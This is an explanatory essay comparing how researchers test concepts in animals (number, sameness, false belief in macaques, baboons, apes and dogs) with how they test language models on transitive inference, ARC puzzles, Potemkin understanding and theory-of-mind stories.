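Brannon and Terrace (2000) trained macaques to touch displays of one to four items in ascending order. They used seven kinds of displays, each designed to block a different way of succeeding without number, as Rane and colleagues describe in *Position*. A monkey that relied on area would fail on the displays where area was misleading, so consistent success across all seven kinds is much better evidence of using number than a high average is. The monkeys could also correctly order pairs of displays with five to nine items without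 training on those numbers, which is difficult to explain by memory for particular displays.

### Matching one relation to another

An animal may score well on a matching task, even with new pictures, without having the idea of "same". Song and colleagues point out that it may simply perceive that two pictures match, as a person might notice a familiar face without thinking about sameness. In a harder task, the animal learns to sort pairs of pictures into "same" and "different" and must then sort new pairs.

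In relational matching-to-sample, the sample is a pair of items, and the subject has to choose another pair whose members are related in the same way. None of the items in the sample appear among the choices.

| Sample | First choice | Second choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | Two stars | A moon and a cross | Two stars |
| A square and a circle | Two hearts | An arrow and a ring | An arrow and a ring |

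In the top row, neither choice looks like the triangles, so matching by appearance doesn't help. The subject has to notice that the triangles are the same as each other and that the stars are too, then match one relation to the other.

Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001) taught two baboons a version of this task with 16 pictures in each display. The baboons could also do it with samples made of new pictures. But a display of 16 different pictures looks much more varied than a display of 16 identical ones, and an animal could use this overall variety without comparing any two pictures. Researchers measure variety by entropy:

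H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the display that each kind of picture makes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. With only two pictures, the entropy is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different. An animal that responds to variety should therefore find small displays harder, even though two pictures can differ just as much in a small display as in a large one. When the experimenters varied the number of pictures and mixed identical pictures with different ones, the results suggested that the baboons relied heavily on entropy. They did match displays by a relation among the pictures, but that relation was probably closer to "varied" than to "different".

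### Morgan's Canon and its critics

Controls often leave more than one possible explanation. Many researchers then apply Morgan's Canon and prefer the explanation that involves the lower mental process. In practice this is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to link a stimulus with food, or an action with its result. One argument for this preference is that associative learning occurs in so many species that it is a reasonable first guess for any animal.

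The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich to the preference for associative explanations. If researchers attribute every ambiguous result to associative learning, it will seem more widespread than it is, and they will then use that to justify the preference. This is a real danger, except in cases where experiments have ruled out the alternatives. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss add that sceptics need to justify treating the absence of an ability as the default. Researchers need a default hypothesis to calculate the result of a statistical test, but not to choose between two psychological explanations.

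Critics also complain that the Canon leads researchers to miss abilities in order to avoid attributing them falsely. Suppose that 50 of 100 species have a certain ability. A strict test that detects it in 60% of the species that have it, and wrongly finds it in 2% of those that do not, misses it in 20 species and falsely attributes it to one. A more lenient test, with rates of 90% and 20%, misses it in 5 species and falsely attributes it to 10. The strict test makes more errors overall (21 against 15), but 20 of them are missed abilities, which researchers who follow the Canon are more willing to accept.

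Which test is better depends partly on how much harm its errors could do. In 2013, lawyers petitioned a New York court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a dark shed, and based their case partly on research into what chimpanzees can understand. If researchers miss an ability that makes isolation harmful, an animal like Tommy may suffer. The potential harm is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, though it does not strengthen that evidence.

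Another problem, according to the philosopher Cameron Buckner, is that researchers often hold animals to a standard that people do not meet either. He calls this "anthropofabulation", meaning that people measure intelligence against an exaggerated view of their own. Observers may conclude that an animal lacks a concept because it uses a shortcut, while assuming without a test that people do the same task by pure reasoning. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who is generally cautious about crediting animals with human abilities, also argues that simple and unconscious processes explain more human behaviour than people expect.

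Researchers can give people the same test to avoid treating any sensitivity to variety as proof that an animal does not understand "same" and "different". Fagot and colleagues trained two people on the task they had used with the baboons, and found that the people's behaviour was similar to the baboons' in some respects and different in others. However, two people are too few to show what is typical.

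### How controls build up

One experiment seldom rules out every rival explanation, so researchers add controls over time, often in reply to critics. The dispute over whether infants prefer helpers took 17 years. The original 2007 study already had control conditions, which Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. They tested whether the infants simply liked upward movement or were responding to some other difference unrelated to helping, and the infants showed no clear preference in those conditions. But none of the controls separated helping from the climber's bounce.

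The original experiment had not separated the two, so in 2012 the critics had to make new scenes, which introduced other differences. The original study's first author argued in 2015 that these differences obscured the climber's goal. If so, the infants could not have seen anyone as helping, and the 2012 result would be due to the materials and would not show that infants are indifferent to helping.

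Both sides had assumed that infants reliably choose the helper when they see scenes like the original ones. The 37-laboratory replication of 2024 failed to confirm this. A large replication soon after 2007 might have saved them years of argument over what caused the preference.

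## Concept tests given to language models

Some researchers now test language models much as others test animals, using controls and studying the kinds of mistakes a model makes. This takes more work than running a benchmark, and it has revealed cases where a model answers correctly without having the concept being tested. However, the researchers sometimes conclude more than their results support.

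### Who beats whom

Someone who knows that Ann beats Bob at chess and that Bob beats Carl will expect Ann to beat Carl. Psychologists call this transitive inference and tested children on it as early as 1911. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) cites later studies of it in monkeys, rats, fish and paper wasps.

In *Position*, Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In most of the tasks, the prompt gave six comparisons that linked seven items in order, and GPT-4o had to pick the bigger of two items. In the hardest task, it had to learn the order from feedback.

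| Items | Help from general knowledge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, from largest to smallest | Yes | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | None | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | Misleading | 78% |
| Words in a hidden order, learned from feedback | None | 40% |

GPT-4o could have ranked the correctly ordered animals without inference, using size information from its training. When the order was reversed, that information would have given the wrong answer. People tend to reason less accurately too when a conclusion contradicts what they know. The random strings are therefore the fairest of the written tests, and GPT-4o's 92% on them is a high score. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability for transitive inference, but this conclusion rests mainly on the feedback task.

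That task works like an animal experiment. The experimenters put seven unrelated words, here called A to G, in a hidden order. On each trial GPT-4o chose between two neighbouring words, and the next message told it whether it was correct. A was correct against B, B against C, and so on to F against G. GPT-4o received each of the six pairs ten times in mixed order and learned them within three to five trials. The experimenters then tested it on words that had never appeared together, such as B and F.

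B and F make a good test pair because each had been correct in half of its trials. A had always been correct and G never, so a subject could get pairs with those words right by remembering how often each word had been correct. A draft of the paper says that the test left out A and G, but it also reports results for words up to six places apart, and only A and G are that far apart. If the test did include those pairs, GPT-4o's chance-level performance is even more surprising.

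This may not have been a failure of inference, because the feedback does not logically imply that B beats F. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock loses to paper. The written tasks ruled out such a cycle by using the phrase "bigger than", which guarantees that the items can be ranked in order.

### Passing without inference

A pass would not have proved inference either. Suppose a learner keeps a score for each word, like a chess rating, and every score starts at 0. When word X is correct and word Y is wrong, X gains and Y loses the same amount:

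change = 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−(X − Y)))

X and Y are the two current scores, and p is the probability that the learner would choose X. An unlikely result therefore changes the scores more than a likely one. The table gives the scores if each round includes all six neighbouring pairs and the changes take effect at the end of the round.

| After round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
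| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −1.20 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.30 | −2.81 |

In the first round, only the scores of A and G change, because each of the other words wins once and loses once. In the second round, B loses less to A than it gains from C, because A was already the favourite. The effect spreads inwards, and after three rounds all seven scores are in the right order. After ten rounds, the learner would choose B over F 93% of the time and B over D 79% of the time, although it has never seen either pair.

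The learner does better on B and F than on B and D because the scores of B and F are further apart. People, pigeons and macaques also do better when the items are further apart in the order, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. GPT-4o showed the same effect in the written tasks. Since a learner that only keeps scores shows it too, the effect is not evidence of human-like reasoning.

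Researchers have built several learners that pass this kind of test. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models. After training only on neighbouring pairs from a seven-item series, it chose the correct item more often than chance at every distance between items, and it showed the symbolic distance effect.

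GPT-4o failed a task that a very simple learner can pass. The comparison is not quite fair, because animals and these networks change internally over many trials, whereas GPT-4o's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so it has to work out the order from the earlier messages.

Experimenters could distinguish inference from score-keeping by teaching two ranked series, A to D and E to H, and then showing once that D beats E. A subject that infers the combined order should choose C over F. A score-keeping learner would choose F, because F has a higher score from the original training than C, and the new trial changes neither score.

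The result also concerns one older model that answered without reasoning at length. A newer reasoning model could write down the six winners, arrange them in a line and read off the answer, so the models of 2026 may not fail in the same way.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set that groups such puzzles around 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between people's and GPT-4's performance on ConceptARC.

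By 2025 the best model had closed that gap in scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 ConceptARC problems. Using a programming tool, o3 got 76% of the grids right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60% and Claude Sonnet 4 55%, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study. The models also had to state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

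In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. The models receive colours as numbers, such as 2 for red, 5 for grey and 7 for orange. o3 stated the intended rule, but Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid.

For example, in the row red, grey, orange, or 2 5 7, the middle number and the second smallest are both 5, so both rules give grey. In the row grey, red, orange, or 5 2 7, the middle colour is red, but Claude's rule still gives grey because 5 is still the second smallest number. A tester who used only the first row could not tell the two rules apart.

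The table gives the rules that models and people stated when their grid was correct.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

Mitchell, who worked on the study, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The human figure leaves out the 19% of answers with a missing or unclear rule. It would be 93% if all of those people had the intended rule in mind and 74% if none did, so the gap between people and o3 could be anywhere from 1 to 20 points. Many of those people probably understood the puzzle but explained it badly, so a real gap is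 likely.

People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the size of the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers. In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as & and @. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had become too used to the digits, but accuracy might also have fallen because rows of symbols are harder for it to read. Testers could check this by keeping the digits and changing which colour each one stands for. The grids would be just as easy to read, but a rule based on the size of the numbers would often fail.

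The stated rules are only indirect evidence of how a model found its answer. They matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, but an explanation made up afterwards could match it too. They also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 problems three times, a model's rule got the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. So Claude's odd rule for the middle colour does not show that it lacks the idea of a middle.

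When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores understated, rather than overstated, how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the problems but produced the right grid for only 29%. The models often misread the grid, for example by getting its dimensions wrong, so they could not apply a rule they had described correctly.

### Ten grids instead of one

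An unintended rule can easily give the right answer once, but is less likely to do so many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. All the models they tested were open-weight or trained from scratch. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, and no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

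They take this as a sign that the models struggle to apply a rule consistently. That is partly right, but ten out of ten is a harsh standard. A solver that has the right rule for every puzzle but slips on 5% of the grids would get all ten right on only 60% of the puzzles. If a model instead had a 63.5% chance on every grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so they probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others.

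The puzzles about "same and different" are the most similar to relational matching-to-sample, the task in which baboons matched one relation to another. No model got more than 44% of the grids in this group right, and the models also did badly on counting and ordering. On the original "same and different" puzzles, o3 had scored 83% and people 68%. Both the models and the puzzles were different, so these figures do not show that models have become worse at recognising the relation.

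### Correct definitions and faulty use

A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will give the wrong definition and write faulty haikus. Examiners can therefore choose a few questions that only someone who understands the concept will get right. The researchers call this set of questions a keystone.

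Let f(x) be 1 if a subject treats x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f\* be the correct judgement. A set of questions S is a keystone if any person whose f agrees with f\* on all of S also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its f agrees with f\* on all of S but differs somewhere else. The name refers to the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress his empress.

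The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It first asked the models to define each concept, treating a correct definition as initial evidence of understanding, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
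| Generate | Invent a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, counting only concepts the model defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for classification so that random guessing would score 1. This makes the models look worse at classifying than at the other tasks, even though they made fewer errors when classifying.

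In one case, GPT-4o explained that an ABAB poem rhymes on alternate lines and then completed one with a word that did not rhyme. It recognised this when asked. Allen treats noticing one's own errors as evidence of a concept, but would want the model to notice them without being asked.

The researchers measured how often each model contradicted itself by asking it for an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asking in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did so only 2% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong. The researchers attribute the failures partly to incoherence, which may be right for GPT-4o but does not explain most of DeepSeek-R1's errors.

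### What the Potemkin result lacks

The study's main weakness is that it gives no measured error rate for people. The researchers offer examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes the missing comparison as a shortcoming, though the writer guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models. The post halves all three rates, but the study had doubled only the classification rate, so the post's figure of 20% for generating and editing is probably too low.

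The theory depends on this comparison because it assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. But some students can recite a definition and still misapply it. If such students are common, a definition is not a keystone for people either, and the models' errors are more like human ones than the name suggests. Mancoridis and colleagues added correctly classified examples to the keystone and found that this improved the models' later results only modestly.

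Some of the tasks also have auxiliary demands. Language models process text as tokens rather than sounds, which makes it harder for them to count syllables or find rhymes. A model might have an accurate concept of a haiku and still miscount the syllables in a line.

The formal definition is also too strict to be useful alone, since a single careless error makes f differ from f\*. *PotARCin* (2026) applies the same idea to ARC by testing each rule in five ways. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time, even if its errors were random. The paper tries to allow for such errors by comparing questions of several kinds with the same number of questions of one kind. If the model fails more often on the mixed questions, it is probably inconsistent and not just careless.

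Even without a human comparison, the study shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept. The models defined nearly everything correctly, including concepts they then misused. A correct definition was about as probable whether or not the model could use the concept, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the definition should hardly change anyone's opinion about that ability.

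### Two differences from testing animals

Unlike pigeons, language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of the tests in this section. They can explain transitive inference persuasively when asked, and the original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023. A model may therefore recognise a standard test and the answer the experimenters expect. Testers can make this less likely by changing the setting as well as the items. Familiarity does not guarantee success, though, since GPT-4o had very likely been trained on descriptions of the seven-item task and still failed it.

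Testers can also give a model many new items with little effort. The pigeons that learned to match cartoons needed long training, whereas the ConceptARC generator can produce thousands of puzzles automatically. The puzzles still need checking, and Mondorf and colleagues had to correct 6.2% of theirs. A tester can also put each puzzle to the model in a new conversation, so the model, unlike a rewarded pigeon, learns nothing from earlier puzzles.

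## False-belief tests in children, apes and language models

Psychologists have used versions of the same test to check whether children, apes and language models understand that someone can believe something false and will act on it. This understanding is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others.

The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a common version of the false-belief test in which a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, although the child knows the marble is in the box.

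### Why the belief has to be false

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and she consistently chose the photograph that showed the solution. Premack and Woodruff thought she understood what the person wanted. But she could also have chosen the photograph that showed what she would have done herself, or one that she associated with the scene.

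Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, each suggested a better test of whether an animal attributes beliefs. In Harman's version, a chimpanzee and its companion both see someone put a banana in a pot. While the companion is distracted, the person moves the banana to another pot. If the chimpanzee expects its companion to reach into the first pot, it is probably taking account of what the companion believes.

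The test uses a false belief because a child who ignores beliefs and simply reports where the marble is will give the wrong answer. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble to the box, she would look for it there, and that child would also say "the box". The likelihood ratio for a correct answer would be about 1, so the answer would provide little or no evidence that a child takes Sally's belief into account.

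Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children's understanding of false beliefs in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. Across two stories of this kind, none of the three- to four-year-olds were right both times, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Children who guessed would get both right about a quarter of the time, so the youngest were probably basing their answers on where the chocolate really was.

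### Where apes look

Apes cannot answer questions about Sally, and they had failed several false-belief tests in which they had to choose between containers of food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues instead measured where apes looked while watching films. In one film, an ape-like character called King Kong steals a stone from a man and hides it in one of two boxes while the man watches. After the man leaves, King Kong takes the stone away. The man then returns and reaches towards the space between the boxes, while an eye tracker records which box the watching ape looks at first.

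In both versions of the film, King Kong moved the stone to the second box before removing it, but the man saw this move in only one of them. He therefore falsely believed the stone was in the second box if he had seen the move, and in the first box if he had not. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, could not succeed in both versions.

Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the man thought the stone was. In a similar film about King Kong hiding in a haystack, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the haystack where the man thought King Kong was. Apes guessing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as the haystack result about 10% of the time, so that result alone could be luck, but the two results together are much harder to explain that way.

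The apes never saw what the man did when his belief was false, so they could not have learned the answer from the films. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that general cues, such as movement on the screen, had guided the apes' eyes. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) checked this with a control experiment that used inanimate objects, and they think the results rule out Heyes's explanation.

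### The behaviour-rule objection

In the early 2000s the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised a more general objection to such experiments. An ape cannot observe a belief, so it would have to work out what someone believes from visible facts, such as where the person was looking. But it could instead use a rule that links those facts directly to what the person will do next. Both methods would lead to the same prediction, so the experiment could not show which one the ape used.

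Krupenye and colleagues accept that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" could in principle explain success on any false-belief test in which someone moves an object.

Defenders of theory of mind in apes reply that it explains the results of many different experiments, while the behaviour-rule account needs a new rule for each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. It also cites Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, who object that the behaviour-rule account can only "predict" a finding after someone has discovered it. These are good reasons to prefer theory of mind as an explanation of the research as a whole, but they carry less weight for the moved-object tests, where one short rule is enough. A follower of Morgan's Canon would choose that rule, but a better way to decide is to run an experiment in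 which the two explanations predict different results.

### A barrier that only the ape has looked through

Heyes had proposed such an experiment in 1998. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, but one pair is opaque and the other is see-through. It then watches someone else wear one pair. The wearer's behaviour gives no clue to whether they can see, so the subject has to rely on its own experience of the goggles.

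Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), replaced the goggles with a barrier covered in white cloth. They tested 47 apes. For about half of them the cloth was opaque, and for the others it was a mesh they could see through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance. Each ape spent about five minutes with one of the barriers while an experimenter held food and other objects beside and behind it.

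After a short reminder the next day, all the apes watched the same film. The man sees King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes and then goes behind the barrier. King Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The man returns and reaches between the boxes.

| Explanation | Prediction after experience with the opaque barrier | Prediction after experience with the see-through barrier |
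|---|---|---|
| Apes use their own experience to work out what the man saw | Look more at the first box | No preference |
| Apes follow a rule based only on the actions in the film | Look more at the first box | Look more at the first box |
| Apes follow a rule about clear lines of sight, including what they learned about the barrier | Look more at the first box | No preference |

The researchers scored how long each ape looked at the boxes:

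score = (T − D)/(T + D)

T is the time spent looking at the box where the man last saw the object, and D is the time spent looking at the other box. A score of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means that the ape spent 75% of the combined time looking at the first box. Apes familiar with the opaque barrier preferred the first box, while the others had no significant preference. A difference at least this large between the groups would occur in about 3% of such experiments if the type of barrier had no effect.

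This counts against the rule based only on the film, because both groups had watched the same actions. But the evidence is modest. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, which had been the main measure in 2016. The researchers also excluded trials with an earlier black barrier, partly because it had frightened one chimpanzee. This was reasonable, but changes made during an experiment make a chance result more likely.

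Kano and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about lines of sight could still explain their results. An ape could learn that the barrier blocks its own view and then apply a general rule about where people search after something has blocked theirs. However, the ape would then be applying what it learned from its own viewpoint to someone else, which is already a good part of understanding that others can see.

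The apes might also track where a person last encountered an object without having the idea of a belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describe a minimal system of this kind. It could predict where someone will look for a moved object, but not what someone will do if they are wrong about what an object is, such as when they take a sponge for a rock. Testing apes on such mistakes would show whether they have more than the minimal system.

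### What replications have found

Chimpanzees had already passed one version of the goggles test in 2015. They tried to steal a competitor's food more often from behind a screen they knew from experience to be opaque than from behind one they knew to be see-through. But they did not use this kind of experience when following a person's gaze.

Dogs did not use their own experience of a barrier in either situation. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with screens hidden inside coloured tunnels. In one experiment, they first checked whether the dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the test, 23 had gone to the correct tunnel first. Yet the dogs were no more likely to follow a person's gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. The check makes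 it unlikely that the dogs failed because they had forgotten the screens.

The looking test has been harder to replicate with human toddlers, for whom psychologists originally designed it. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study with 160 toddlers and with two of its original authors on the team. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards the place where the person was about to act, even when predicting the action did not require thinking about beliefs. If toddlers do not look ahead, researchers cannot use their looks to infer what they think someone believes. Kaltefleiter (2022) reports another failed replication, of a related test, with 185 children tested at ages two, three and four.

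*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a study by many laboratories, tested the easier distinction between knowledge and ignorance. The gaze of 703 adults clearly differed depending on whether the agent was knowledgeable or ignorant, but the results for 521 toddlers were less conclusive.

So far the ape results have held up better. In the group with the opaque barrier, the preference for the first box matched the 2016 result for the same version of the film. The preference remained when the researchers left out apes that had already seen that version. The researchers suggest that dramatic films keep apes' attention on what the actor will do. Halina (2021) argues that different types of replication have different benefits. The 2019 study added a new control, but much of the same team ran it, and most of the apes had taken part before. A separate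 team with new apes could check for problems that the two studies share.

### Written stories for language models

Language models can read a story like Sally's, so testers can ask them about it. Michal Kosinski did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, first released in February 2023 and published in 2024 with newer models and stricter controls. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. Each of the 40 tasks consisted of a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and versions of all four with the contents or places swapped. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 questions about these eight stories correctly.

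The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. The best GPT-3.5 models solved 20%, and older models solved none. The scoring was strict, because a model had to answer all 16 questions in a task correctly to solve it. If errors were independent, a model would need to get about 98% of the questions right to solve 75% of the tasks (0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75). Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds tested in earlier studies, but those children did not have to pass eight versions of each story.

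A model that always named the label or the original hiding place would fail the true-belief stories. The stories were also newly written, so GPT-4 could not simply recall the answers. But its training text almost certainly included many descriptions of the Sally and Anne test with explanations of the answer, and GPT-4 may have relied on those to answer new stories with a familiar plot.

### Small changes to the stories

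Tomer Ullman had already changed the plot in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which appeared in February 2023, after Kosinski's first version. He tested GPT-3.5, the best model in that version. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would think it contained chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. It made similar mistakes when Sam could not read the label. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

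The models may, however, have understood that Sam would believe what she saw, but failed to work out that she would see the popcorn. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi and colleagues added sentences that spelled out ordinary inferences, such as that someone who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. Models did better on the altered stories when these sentences were included.

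People also find the altered stories hard. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on several tests. The models and the people did almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but people failed on half of these too. The models' failures are therefore weaker evidence that models differ from people than they first seemed.

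### A failure and a pass that both misled

In another of Strachan and colleagues' tests, the reader has to notice when someone says something tactless without realising it. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new home, and her friend Lisa says they are horrible and she hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

GPT-4 often replied that it was unclear from the story whether Lisa knew, which counted as wrong. When the researchers then asked whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, GPT-4 nearly always chose correctly. It had apparently made the inference but tended not to commit to an answer.

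Llama 2 scored higher than people on the original question, but it also tended to answer that the speaker did not know when the story implied that they did. Its high score probably came from a bias towards that answer. GPT-4 had an ability that its low score did not show.

### Stating a belief and predicting an action

A model may correctly say what someone knows but fail to use that to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short stories in which a character lacks some information. For example, Mary picks up a closed can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable.

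| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with reminders and prompted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the character know? | 95.6% | Not applicable |
| What will she do? | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| Was her action reasonable? | 15.3% | 94.7% |

Each question had two options, so 49.5% is no better than guessing and 15.3% is far worse. The lower score suggests that GPT-4o judged Mary by what the reader knows. Yet GPT-4 had already predicted where characters would look in Kosinski's stories, so predicting actions was not the only difficulty. The new stories did not resemble the famous test, and nothing in the questions about actions prompted the model to think about what Mary knew. When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its earlier answer and asked it to reason about Mary's state of mind, most of the errors disappeared.

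Apes had shown nearly the opposite pattern. They anticipated where a mistaken person would search, but could not say what the person believed.

Results for newer models are mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o at predicting actions but still misjudged many of them. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), Lupu, Willi and Foerster built versions of two classic psychology experiments into a word-guessing game. The leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older models on these tests. The game also requires a model to follow its rules and guess word associations, so a model could score poorly without misunderstanding the other players. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger in general, so these results are a poor guide to how they would do.

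### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to an unclear goal. Some researchers want to know whether a model behaves as people do, and others whether it reaches its answers by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues also argue that many tests do not measure theory of mind alone, because they require other abilities.

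If the goal is to match people's behaviour, a model should make the mistakes that people make, and a perfect score on the altered stories could even count against it. A perfect score would also not be enough to show that the model reasons as people do, because it could reach the same answers in another way. The 75% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 is more relevant to whether it matches people's behaviour than to whether it reasons as they do.

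### A barrier test for a model that has read the literature

Controls have ruled out several of the same rival explanations for apes and for models, but not all of them.

| Rival explanation | Control with apes | Control with models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from where the object really is | King Kong removes the object before the man searches | False-belief stories |
| Favouring a fixed place or word | Films with different correct boxes | True-belief stories and swapped contents |
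| Having learned the answer to this kind of test | Films that never show a search based on a false belief | New and altered stories, which rule this out only in part |
| Following a rule based on visible actions | The barrier | None in these studies |

Ullman's transparent bag is not equivalent to the barrier in the ape study, because the story describes the bag as transparent and a model's training data includes a great deal of text about transparent things. The apes had to learn about an unfamiliar barrier from their own experience, and the film did not show whether the man could see through it.

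Testers could give a model an invented barrier, such as a file format called "velm". The model opens several velm files, which it can read in half of the conversations but which appear blank in the other half. Every conversation then continues with the same story, in which Ana, who has the same software as the model, sees a colleague put a contract in folder A. The colleague moves it to folder B and sends Ana a velm file that says so. Ana opens the file and goes to get the contract. The model should predict that she will look in folder B if it could read velm files itself, and in folder A if it could not.

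Testers would first have to check that the model had learned whether velm files are readable, as Lonardo and colleagues did with the dogs. They could also test the model's actions, for example by letting it send a single message and seeing whether it tells Ana where the contract is. In some conversations, Ana's software should differ from the model's in a way the model has already encountered. A model that assumed everyone could read whatever it could read would then make the wrong prediction.

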